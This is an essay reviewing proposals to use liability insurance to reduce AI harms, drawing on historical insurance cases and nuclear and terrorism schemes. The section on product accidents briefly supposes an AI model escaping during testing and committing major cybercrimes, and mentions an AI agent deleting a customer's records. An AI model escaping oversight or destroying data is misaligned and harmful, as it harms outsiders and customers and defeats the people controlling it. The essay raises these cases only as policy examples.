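Trout tries to predict when insurance will reduce harm overall. The first step is to look for distortions, the reasons firms take the wrong amount of care without insurance, and the second is to ask whether insurers will make the effort to correct them. Insurance can achieve only as much as there are distortions to correct, since a firm that already takes the right amount of care has nothing to gain from an insurer's supervision. Trout relies mostly on theory and does not estimate the size of any effect, so the model can help identify where insurance is most promising but not how many accidents it would prevent.

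Trout finds several distortions in the AI industry besides developers being judgment-proof. A developer pays the full cost of its safety research, but its competitors can copy many of the results. An insurer that covered several developers would benefit from fewer accidents at all of them, so it would have more reason to fund that research. Developers also share a reputation, so a serious accident at one could turn the public against the rest, as Three Mile Island did in nuclear power. Yet each developer would prefer that the others pay to prevent such an accident.

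Other distortions come from how people think about rare disasters. A manager who expects to stay for three years may ignore an accident expected once in fifty years, but a premium puts part of its cost in this year's budget. Insurers also have to think about such events because they must hold capital for very bad years. But overconfident firms tend to buy too little insurance.

Insurance is less able to correct the race for market share. If an insurer only charged a fair premium, a developer would face the same choice between safety and speed as it would without insurance. The insurer can change that choice by requiring certain safeguards, and it has little reason to care which developer wins the race. Trout expects this to produce a minimum level of safety rather than the ideal one.

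A firm close to running out of money is another hard case. Evans and Gilpatric, whose model Trout discusses, find that a firm more likely to fail from weak profits than from a lawsuit spends even less on care than its limited assets would suggest. They doubt that insurance would help much and would rather require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Trout replies that such a rule could push more firms towards closure and that insurers can demand safeguards as well as charge premiums.

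### Why ordinary product accidents offer little gain

Trout separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers, which he calls product accidents, from those that hurt outsiders. A chatbot that gives a user bad advice causes a small product accident. If a model escaped during testing and committed major cybercrimes, most of its victims would be outsiders.

Customers can punish an unsafe seller by leaving or by paying less. This gives the seller a reason to be careful even if nobody sues, so liability matters less and an insurer has less to add. Frequent small accidents also let a firm learn quickly what it is doing wrong. Outsiders, who buy nothing from the firm, can't punish it this way, so their protection depends much more on the law. If the accident is also rare and severe, the firm can't learn from experience and may not be able to pay for the damage. Trout therefore expects insurance to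 help most with rare, severe harm to outsiders, provided that insurers cover it.

This is a problem for a forecast that relies on product liability and on small vendors buying insurance to win customers. The wholesaler that lost $3 million when an AI agent deleted its records was a customer of the software firm. The firm already had a strong reason to prevent the accident, because its customers could take their business elsewhere. An insurer's demand for backups might still help, but Trout's theory gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

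An important exception is when customers can't punish unsafe products because they can't tell which ones are unsafe. An insurer's certificate may then be useful, because the insurer loses money if it approves a bad product. AIUC, Trout's employer, serves vendors whose customers have this problem, so its business depends more on this exception than on the kind of accident for which Trout thinks insurance is most valuable.

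Trout's categories also differ from the legal ones. A pedestrian hit by a defective car may have a product liability claim, but Trout would count the pedestrian as an outsider. Product liability could therefore support the forecast better where AI products endanger people who did not buy them.

### When insurers will make the effort

The second step in Trout's model depends partly on who the policyholder is. Supervising one large company costs less than supervising thousands of small ones with the same total coverage. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. The few companies that build frontier models would justify that attention, and they can supply the technical information insurers need. A small business that uses an AI agent is more likely to get a standard policy and a questionnaire.

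The type of risk matters too. Insurers often enter a new market by selling limited cover and using the claims to work out what to charge. This is too risky with catastrophes, so they have to study the danger in advance or refuse to cover it. They also have to recognise the danger. Life insurers had long planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, according to Trout, while business-interruption insurers had overlooked the risk and suffered heavy losses.

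Insurers' usual tools don't work for some risks. Asbestos claims arrived decades after workers had breathed in the fibres, too late for higher premiums to change what their employers had done. Insurance can also encourage crime, since kidnappers may demand more if they expect an insurer to pay. AI has some of these problems, because the technology changes quickly, there is little claims data, and criminals can adapt their methods to get round safeguards.

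Trout finds that mutual and specialist insurers have the best record. A mutual is owned by its policyholders, who benefit directly when its losses fall and may know enough about one another's work to spot carelessness. A specialist can employ experts in one industry. One insider told Trout that a general insurer required to cover some AI catastrophes as part of a broader policy might at best set up a working group, and at worst give the job to someone who was already too busy.

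These conditions are unlikely to arise on their own for AI catastrophes, so Trout wants a mandate. Existing policies exclude many of the worst events, and captive insurers have little independence from the companies they cover.

### Cutting liability without cutting harm

A liability insurer pays when its customer is legally responsible for harm, not whenever its customer causes it. The insurer can therefore reduce its payments by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to win claims. Trout considers the second the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail.

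Suppose a group of AI companies causes $10 million of harm a year, and victims manage to prove negligence for half of it. Their insurer pays $5 million. It has $1 million to spend and two ways to use it:

| How the insurer spends $1m | Harm | Insurer pays under negligence | Insurer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10m | $5m | $10m |
| Better safeguards | $7m | $3.5m | **$7m** |
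| Lawyers who halve the victims' success in proving negligence | $10m | **$2.5m** | $10m |

Under negligence, the lawyers save the insurer $2.5 million and the safeguards save it only $1.5 million, so the insurer hires the lawyers and the harm stays at $10 million. Under strict liability, liability does not depend on negligence, so these lawyers save nothing and the safeguards save $3 million.

According to Trout, cyber insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. An AI insurer could have a similar reason to discourage a developer from keeping detailed records of dangerous test results.

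Under strict liability, the insurer can still dispute whether the AI system caused the harm, how much compensation is due, and whether the developer or the deployer should pay. A law that clearly specified which company is responsible would leave less to dispute. Disclosure rules also help because they make it harder to hide what went wrong. Trout's historical example is workers' compensation, which made American employers responsible for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, and Trout gives insurers' inspectors and engineers some of the credit, although machinery was improving as well.

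In the example, stricter liability doubles the insurer's payments before any improvement in safety, so premiums would have to rise and some insurers might leave the market. It also requires courts or legislatures to change the law, which supports the conditional version of the forecast.

### Safety work that rivals can copy

Even an insurer that wants to reduce harm may be unable to recover the cost of doing so. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million a year developing the tests that let the developer in the first example halve its risk. The fair premium is now $20 million, but the insurer has to charge $25 million to pay for its research. A rival that did no research can see that the developer passes the tests and offer to cover it for $21 million. If the insurer expects this, it may never develop the tests. Abraham and Schwarcz see this as one of the main limits on what competing insurers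 can do.

A mutual that covered most of the industry, or any insurer with a monopoly, would have less to fear from rivals. Competing insurers can also share the cost of research, as American car insurers do, but Trout regards such cooperation as unusual. Competition can also weaken supervision because insurers fighting for customers may cut prices too far and ask for fewer safeguards.

A monopoly insurer could hold back safety research under negligence law. Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so better safety practices at one developer can make the others look careless. An insurer that covered them all would want each one to meet the current standard, but it might oppose research that raised the standard and exposed its other customers to more claims. Under strict liability, it would pay for their accidents regardless of the standard, so it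 would have more reason to support the research.

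## Case histories of fire, boilers, cars and anaesthesia

Rivals can copy safety research, so insurers have sometimes paid for it together. American fire insurers shared the cost of inspecting whole cities, New England mill owners formed mutuals, and most car insurers fund a single crash-testing institute. Supporters of the forecast often cite such cases as proof that insurers can make a dangerous technology safer.

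The table shows who did what in each case. It includes steamboats because Congress chose public inspection for the same hazard that insurers later tackled in factories.

| Case | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | Cost of ignoring the rules | When government stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia houses, from 1752 | The insurer's directors | Carpenters working for the insurer | Higher premium or no cover | Insurers petitioned the city for a ban on wooden buildings in 1795 |
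| New England mills, from 1835 | Mutuals owned by the mills | The mutuals' inspectors | Cancelled policy | Much later, through building codes |
| City buildings and electrical goods, from the 1890s | Insurers' associations and their laboratory | Private testers and city inspectors | Higher premiums or lost sales, then legal penalties | As cities adopted the codes, especially after 1904 |
| Factory boilers, from 1866 | One insurer, then a committee of engineers | The insurer's inspectors, then state ones too | No cover, then legal penalties | Massachusetts from about 1907, many other states after 1915 |
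| Steamboat boilers, from 1838 | Congress | Federal inspectors | Fines or loss of licence | From the start |
| Cars, from 1959 | Federal regulators, using insurers' research | Carmakers and a federal agency | Recalls and fines, or lost sales after a bad crash rating | 1966 |
| Anaesthesia, from 1985 | The doctors' professional society | Hospitals and malpractice insurers | Weaker defence in court, sometimes higher premiums | Some states from the late 1980s |

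### Fire

The Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped to found, sent a carpenter to survey each house before insuring it. *Surveying the Present*, a history from the company's archive, says that the company charged its lowest rates for brick houses with thick party walls and a door onto a railed roof, and its highest for wooden houses. From 1768 the company would not survey a house outside the city until the owner had fitted a trap door and iron rails on the roof. In 1769 it stopped insuring wooden buildings.

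This refusal encouraged people to build in brick, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*. In the early 1780s the company also stopped covering houses with trees in front, because trees could feed a fire. Members who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival insurer in 1784, and the Contributionship dropped the rule in 1810.

Refusing to insure wooden houses also did not stop people from building them next to insured ones. In 1795 the Philadelphia Contributionship joined other insurers in asking the city to ban wooden buildings in crowded districts, according to the company's *Timeline*. A fire in 1850 still destroyed 354 buildings. Trout and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis without regulation, since his own company asked for regulation within half a century.

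The factory mutuals of New England went much further. Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Providence, had put in fire doors and an early sprinkler system, but his insurer would not lower his premium, according to the Hagley museum and library. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded their own insurer. It accepted only well-protected factories, according to the biographical article *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, and charged them less than other insurers did.

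*The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) describes fifty years of work at a similar company, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual. Edward Atkinson was the company's president and had an interest in praising it, but his account is detailed. Until 1878 an officer visited each mill about once a year. Atkinson introduced quarterly inspections and cancelled the policies of mills that could not reach a proper standard. He also searched the company's records for the causes of past fires. Many had started with broken lanterns, and a search of the members' mills found no safe ones. Developing a safe, cheap lantern took five years. Atkinson reported no large loss from a faulty lantern after that.

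The company even changed products made by firms it did not insure. After a fire jumped from loom to loom across a weaving room, tests showed that 24 per cent of the lubricating oil evaporated in ten hours at a temperature a hot bearing could easily reach. Atkinson told the makers of such oils that he would warn every member mill not to buy them. They threatened to sue, then changed how they distilled the oil. A year later he wanted some of the dangerous kind for an experiment and could not find any on sale. An insurer that covered enough of the companies deploying a developer's AI model might be able to put similar pressure on the developer, even though it has no contract with the developer.

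Atkinson made automatic sprinklers a condition of cover from about 1880, although two of his fellow insurers opposed them outright. He thought larger and faster factories would otherwise ruin the mutuals. A discount would probably have worked more slowly, because sprinklers cost about $1 for every $100 of property, while the company's fire losses averaged only 16.5 cents per $100 a year over fifty years. Even if sprinklers had prevented every loss, they would have taken six years to pay for themselves. With the condition in place, installation was more than half done in ten years and complete in twenty.

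Atkinson expected losses to average ten cents or less per $100 once every mill had full protection. FM Approvals' *FM Approved Sprinklers* puts the average loss at sites without sprinklers at nearly six times the loss at sites with adequate ones. FM Approvals certifies sprinklers and descends from the factory mutuals. Sprinklers clearly work, but it is harder to say how much safer the insurers made the mills, because they chose careful owners and dropped careless ones, so their losses would have been low in any case.

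The method also could not protect a city. Atkinson would not write policies in crowded districts, where a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbour. He wrote to Boston's mayor about a badly designed building. The city's inspector agreed that the building was dangerous, but nobody could stop it because it complied with the law. Seven years later a fire started there, spread across the street and killed several people.

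The factory mutuals covered only about 4 per cent of the country's insured fire risks. The insurers that covered most of the rest did much less for safety, and for a long time could not pay the claims from a large fire. The historian Dalit Baranoff writes that a fire in 1835 bankrupted 23 of New York's 26 local fire insurers. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 companies doing business there, and policyholders recovered only about 40 per cent of what their insurers owed them. Competition had kept premiums too low to cover a disaster that might come once in a generation.

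Insurers responded by fixing prices together. This made them more financially secure, and they paid about 90 per cent of claims after the great fires in Baltimore in 1904 and San Francisco in 1906, but it did not make buildings safer. According to *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes, 2015), insurers in 1904 typically did not charge lower premiums for fire-resistant construction. Marc Schneiberg, a sociologist whom Rhodes interviewed, says insurers did not mind high average losses as long as they could raise their rates to match. This fits Avraham and Porat's argument that insurers as a group need risk.

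Fire insurers' attitude changed when raising rates became harder. The San Francisco disaster cost them all the underwriting profit they had made since 1860 (Crawford and Goh, 2025, *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*). Customers resisted further increases, and some states began to set rates. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' trade association, published a model building code in 1905 and spent $183,635 inspecting 55 large cities. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 of those cities had together spent $5 million on fire defences.

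Crawford and Goh say the National Board worked to reduce fire risk from its start in 1866. Baranoff says it began as an attempt to fix prices nationally and turned to fire prevention in 1877, after price-fixing had failed twice. Baranoff's account seems to fit better, since premiums still did little to reward safe building in 1904.

Government also helped create the risk-based premiums that now look like a private invention. After an investigation that began in 1910, New York's legislature let insurers keep setting rates together, but required public supervision and premiums based on each building's documented hazards. Owners could then save money by removing a hazard. Insurers also offered cities lower rates in return for passing a building code.

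Insurers started earlier with electricity. They considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, which had miles of electric wiring, and hired an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect it. The next year they paid for him to open the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1895 three people ran 75 tests there on a budget of $3,000. By 1916 the annual budget was $300,000, and manufacturers were paying for tests because buyers trusted the label. Merrill's laboratory could test a lamp, but it had no right to enter a house and inspect the wiring, which required a public inspector with a legal code. Insurers had drafted a code by 1897, and the National Fire Protection Association maintains it today.

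American cities stopped burning down in the decades that followed. Rhodes credits the codes along with better firefighting, the spread of electricity and other improvements, so nobody can say how much the insurers contributed. Crawford and Goh also credit the insurers' early work for much of the fall in the number of American homes affected by fire, from more than 750,000 in 1980 to just over 350,000 in 2023. The link is weak, because by 1980 the first model code was 75 years old, and smoke alarms and a decline in smoking are more obvious causes.

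### Boilers

Boilers allow a more direct comparison, because government and insurers dealt with the same hazard separately. Congress acted first, with an 1838 law that required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The law also strengthened liability by having courts presume an owner negligent if a boiler burst, unless the owner proved otherwise. But it set no technical standard for a safe boiler, and explosions continued. In 1852 Congress limited boiler pressure on passenger steamers and required annual pressure tests and licences for engineers and pilots. In 1966 the historian John Burke credited this second law with reducing explosions.

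Public inspection could still fail badly. In 1865 the steamer *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,800 people, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. The boat could legally carry 376 people, but more than 2,000 were aboard, and one of its boilers had just had a hasty repair. Federal rules covered the boilers and the number of passengers, but nobody enforced them that day.

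The federal laws did not apply to boilers on land. In the 1850s a boiler exploded somewhere in America almost every four days, and many factory owners treated the explosions as acts of God. In 1866 a group of engineers and businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together. Its customers had to let its inspectors in and make the repairs they asked for, or lose their cover.

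The company reported good early results. Its report for one month in 1869, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, said that only one of its 2,500 boilers had been damaged, and only slightly. This was the company's own account of a single month, and it gave no figure for uninsured boilers. In 1888 the company wrote its own construction standards, and the boilermakers' trade association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

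None of this reached uninsured owners. According to a later history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), there were at least 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, or about 250 a year, compared with roughly 90 a year in the 1850s. Factories had many more boilers by then, so each one may well have become safer, but explosions continued through forty years of private inspection.

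After a serious accident in 1906, a five-person board drafted rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. ASME then wrote a code that any state could adopt, with the first edition produced in 1914. An insurance engineer sat on its committee with professors, boilermakers and a steel producer. Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. Manufacturers also had a reason to want a single code, because states were writing their own rules, and one official reported seeing a boiler with 22 different stamps.

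In 1919 state inspectors formed a national board to enforce the ASME code. Insurers kept an important role, because many states accept an inspection by a qualified insurance inspector in place of a public one. This arrangement took about fifty years to develop after the first Hartford policy, while Congress took fourteen years and two attempts to pass a workable steamboat law. The case shows that insurers can act where government has not, though not that they do the job better.

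### Cars

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Trout and colleagues say this was nearly a decade before federal action, and they credit the institute with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Most of that fall came before the institute existed. The rate was about 24 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921, about 5 in 1959 and about 1.5 in 2000, according to federal figures.

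Congress also acted before the institute began testing cars. According to Crawford and Goh, the institute started by supporting other groups' road safety work and became a research organisation only in 1968. That was two years after the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act allowed federal regulators to set standards for every new car. William Haddon, who led the change, had been the first federal highway safety chief, so government experience shaped the insurers' work as well as the other way round.

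The institute's tests then led to the first federal bumper standards and to new rules on fuel systems, which had leaked and caught fire after rear crashes. In 1976 a congressional committee watched film of the institute's airbag tests.

Insurers also fought for airbags in court. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. State Farm, the largest American car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not properly justified the cancellation. The department issued a new rule the next year. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The federal road safety agency estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017.

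This was probably the insurers' greatest contribution to car safety, but they made it by winning a government rule. Their customers were drivers, not carmakers, so they could offer a discount on a car with airbags but could not refuse to insure General Motors' designs as Atkinson refused to insure a mill without sprinklers.

Crash ratings give the forecast better support. The institute began rating new models in its own crash test in 1995, although the government had been publishing crash-test results since 1979. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Eight of the first eleven models did badly, and carmakers redesigned their cars, though no federal standard required them to. A carmaker that ignores such a rating may lose sales. This threat works because buyers can easily understand the rating and because the institute does not depend on carmakers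 for money. Three associations with 80 per cent of the car insurance market founded it, so no single insurer had to worry that rivals would use its research for free.

### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. Their professional society set up the Closed Claims Project in 1985 to find out why patients were being hurt. Anaesthetists visited malpractice insurers, read the files of closed claims, and recorded what had gone wrong in each. One hospital might see a death from anaesthesia only every few years, but the insurers had files from hundreds of hospitals.

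By 1990 the project had examined 1,541 claims. Robert Caplan and colleagues found that 522 of them, about a third, involved breathing problems, and that 85 per cent of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. In many cases the patient had received too little air, or the doctor had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented most of these injuries. A pulse oximeter clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. A capnograph detects the carbon dioxide that a patient breathes out, which shows whether the tube is in the windpipe.

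Harvard's hospitals, as well as the project, helped start the move to monitoring. They adopted monitoring standards in 1985, after their malpractice insurer noticed that anaesthetists accounted for far more than their share of payments. The insurer was a captive, which Trout would expect to be a weak supervisor, but it had good data, which its owners wanted to use. The national society issued similar standards in 1986 and required pulse oximetry from 1990.

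The standards were not law, though some states later added monitoring to their hospital rules. A doctor who ignored them would have struggled to defend a negligence claim, and some insurers charged less to doctors who used the monitors. In 2005 the Wall Street Journal reported that anaesthetists were paying less for malpractice cover, after inflation, than they had twenty years earlier.

Trout and colleagues say that the project helped to sharply reduce deaths. A 1999 Institute of Medicine report gives the usual figures, a fall from two deaths per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. But in 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse estimated the rate at about one in 13,000 and questioned whether it had fallen that much.

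It is also unclear how much the monitors helped. In a Danish trial of 20,802 patients, published in 1993, doctors who had pulse oximeters noticed many more cases of low oxygen, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications or deaths. Deaths were so rare that even this trial could have missed a real benefit. In 2006 the Closed Claims researchers reported that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen since 1975, but that this seemed unrelated to the spread of monitors. Better drugs, training and equipment may explain part of the fall.

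The insurers' files remain valuable even if the monitors did less than people hoped. With records of scattered accidents in one place, it was possible to compile a list of causes that no single hospital could have produced. AI companies and their insurers could compile a similar list for failures of AI agents if they shared their records.

### What the cases share

The hazards in mills were easy to see and the losses came often. Atkinson's company recorded 1,927 fires in fifty years, 93 per cent of which cost it less than $5,000, and it learned from small fires how to prevent large ones. Nuclear insurers, by contrast, have had very few accidents to learn from. Like mill fires, cases of AI agents deleting customers' records will happen often enough for insurers to study, but cases of a model helping someone to make a biological weapon will not.

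The precautions also kept working for a long time. A sprinkler fitted in 1880 still put out fires in 1890, and an inspector could check it in minutes. Cyber insurers have had a harder job because attackers look for ways round each new defence. AI systems change every few months, so an insurer may learn little about next year's model from a test it develops this year.

The insurers that achieved the most also had a way to share the cost. The mill owners owned their insurers, and by 1875 the National Board's members collected over 90 per cent of American fire premiums. AI insurers are far from cooperating like this.

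Private rules usually ended up in law because insurers had no power over some of the people who created the danger, such as the owner of an uninsured factory, a neighbour with a wooden house or a car designer in Detroit. This history supports the weak version of the forecast, gives some support to the conditional version, and gives very little to the idea that private rules can replace statute. The mills are the closest example of replacement, but their owners were protecting their own property, so they and their insurers wanted to prevent the same losses. A developer whose model harms strangers has less reason to cooperate with an insurer.

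Even this may be too generous to insurers, because writers tend to choose the successes. Trout admits that both sides of the debate, including him, have mostly collected examples that suit them. His essay with Dattani and Kvist covers Franklin, Underwriters Laboratories and car safety, but not the insurers who went bankrupt in New York and Chicago or the decades when premiums did not reward safe building. Historians also have little to write about in industries where insurers only paid claims and raised prices.

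A case history also cannot show what would have happened without the insurer. Engineers might have written a boiler code anyway, and doctors might have bought pulse oximeters as soon as they became cheap. A French clergyman visiting Baltimore in 1904 was eager to watch the city burn because, he said, Paris did not have such fires. The comparison is rough because European cities contained much less wood, but it suggests that cities could prevent great fires without the American insurers' programme. Cars allow a fairer comparison because some states required insurance and others did not.

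## Nuclear power and proposals to insure AI catastrophes

A nuclear accident might cost more than insurers could pay, so nuclear power is a closer parallel to an AI catastrophe than mill fires are. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it on their own. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this problem, and many proposals for insuring AI catastrophes borrow from it.

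### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act makes liability insurance a condition of the licence to run a large reactor. It channels liability to the operator, so the operator's insurance pays the victims even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Suppliers therefore need no nuclear cover, and insurers have only one company to inspect. After a major release of radiation, operators give up the defence that they took reasonable care, which makes their liability close to strict. In return, the Act caps the total that victims can collect. The first cap was $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government promised the rest.

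In 1975 Congress created an industry pool, which gradually replaced the government's promise. The table uses current figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | All operators, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
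| Surcharge | All operators, up to another 5 per cent, or $7.9 million a reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide further relief | No set amount |

The first three layers total a little over $16 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the last layer as the government's, but the law commits Congress only to consider whether victims need more money. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) mentions a modelled attack on nuclear plants with losses of more than $240 billion, about fifteen times what the first three layers could pay.

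In 2025 a site with one reactor paid an average of only $1.1 million for its $500 million of private cover, or 0.22 per cent of the limit. Operators pay nothing into the industry pool until the damage from an accident exceeds the private cover. They then all pay the same amount per large reactor, whoever caused the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Every operator therefore has a reason to worry about safety at the worst-run plant in the country.

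It also means that the operator responsible for an accident pays the victims little more than its competitors do. A company with one reactor would owe at most about $166 million beyond its insurance, even if it caused $16 billion of harm. On its own, this would weaken the incentive to be careful, but a bad accident can also destroy the operator's reactor, which is worth billions.

The Act's main test came in 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million available for victims and eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, so the industry pool did not have to contribute. The insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families.

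### Insurers, regulators and the industry's own inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect plants, recommend improvements and investigate claims. Their inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's premium. At $45 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $1.1 million a day. Doubling its premium would cost the operator roughly one day's sales, so the engineers' advice probably matters more than the surcharge.

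The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, has much stronger powers. It licenses reactors, writes binding safety rules, inspects plants and can order them to shut down. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate one another's plants, mostly in private. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the insurance pool's inspections as a supplement to those of the regulator and the institute.

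A fourth body, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual that insures its members' own plants, so its members, like the New England mill owners, are protecting their own property. After Three Mile Island, the regulator worried that an operator might be unable to pay to clean up its site, so it began to require insurance for this. Each site must now have at least $1.06 billion of this cover, which only the mutual sells. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*, the mutual uses nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses and can demand ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money. It has never had to make that demand.

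Trout reports that the pool's engineering ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with the institute's private safety index. The insurers can evidently tell better plants from worse ones, but the correlation does not show that they improved any plant. Trout also says that serious safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". Several organisations inspect the same plants, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the fall.

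Premiums are the best evidence that insurers understood the risk. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer to the real rate. But premiums include a charge for uncertainty, so insurers may have thought accidents rarer than their prices implied. The 1981 study also appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, which may have raised premiums. The insurers were right to be cautious, but their prices do not prove that they could measure the risk well.

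Experience also did not lead insurers to offer much more cover. The $60 million they provided in 1957 would be worth nearly $700 million today, more than the current limit of $500 million. They now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests greater confidence, but after almost seventy years they still leave most of the cost of a large accident to the industry pool.

### Terrorism insurance

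Governments have also stepped in after insurers withdrew from a market. In April 1992 the IRA bombed the City of London, and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain. The next year insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer that can borrow from the Treasury if it runs out of money.

American insurers had usually covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, they excluded it or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold. Some building projects stopped because lenders required insurance that owners could no longer buy.

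The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of policy. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, up to an overall cap, and may recover some or all of its money through surcharges on later policies. The market for terrorism cover revived, but the Act does not require building owners to make their buildings safer. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

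The terrorism programme's yearly exercise may be more useful for safety. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and nearly all the larger insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI exercise would be a cheap way to find risks that insurers have overlooked. But it would not estimate how likely a disaster is, which for AI is at least as hard to judge as the cost.

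### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares two ways of making AI companies buy insurance. The first is a broad mandate that covers many developers and deployers, with limits of around $100 million and few restrictions on what insurers can exclude. Several insurers would probably compete to sell this cover, but they would put little effort into studying catastrophes because they could exclude them. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Trout expects such a mandate to do little for safety.

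The second mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to catastrophes that lawmakers name, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating, and could not use a captive insurer, meaning one that it owns.

Trout expects the insurance market to fail for cover much above $500 million, so developers would have difficulty finding a seller. Insurers suggested to Trout that annual premiums would be 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a nuclear site. If the price reflected only expected claims, each developer's claims would add up to the full policy limit every 10 to 17 years. Much of the premium is probably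 a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association, a shared pool like American Nuclear Insurers. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses, so the threat of being put in the pool should push developers to form the mutual.

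A simple calculation suggests that a mutual could cover a disaster involving one developer. If five developers each paid $160 million a year, or 8 per cent of a $2 billion limit, the mutual would collect $800 million a year and need two and a half years of premiums to pay one full claim. If it could also demand ten times the annual premium, as the nuclear mutual can, it could raise another $8 billion, enough for four full claims. But a disaster involving all five developers could cost it $10 billion, and it would have to ask its members for money just as they faced lawsuits and nervous investors.

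The price would be affordable, since even $200 million a year is less than half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent quarterly rate. But a modest discount for safer models would therefore not change a leading developer's plans by much, so the mutual would have to rely on inspections and conditions of cover.

If the law required AI developers to carry insurance and only the mutual sold it, the mutual's members could keep a new competitor out of business by refusing to insure it. Trout notes that American insurers are exempt from much federal antitrust law, but that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude an AI company. A regulator or a court would probably have to decide whether a refusal was arbitrary.

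### Other proposals for AI catastrophes

An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), follows Price-Anderson more closely. Under its proposal, developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout says this is not a substitute for regulation.

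Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers, has also called for compulsory liability insurance, and he wants public rules as well. He told a London audience that governments must make developers more open about how they manage risk (Hersey 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*).

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest and largest losses. In the nuclear scheme, by contrast, the industry pool pays only after a severe accident. Stetler hopes to avoid "brittle regulation", but the plan includes eligibility criteria that would change over time. These would work much like safety regulations if developers had to meet them to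 get federally backed cover.

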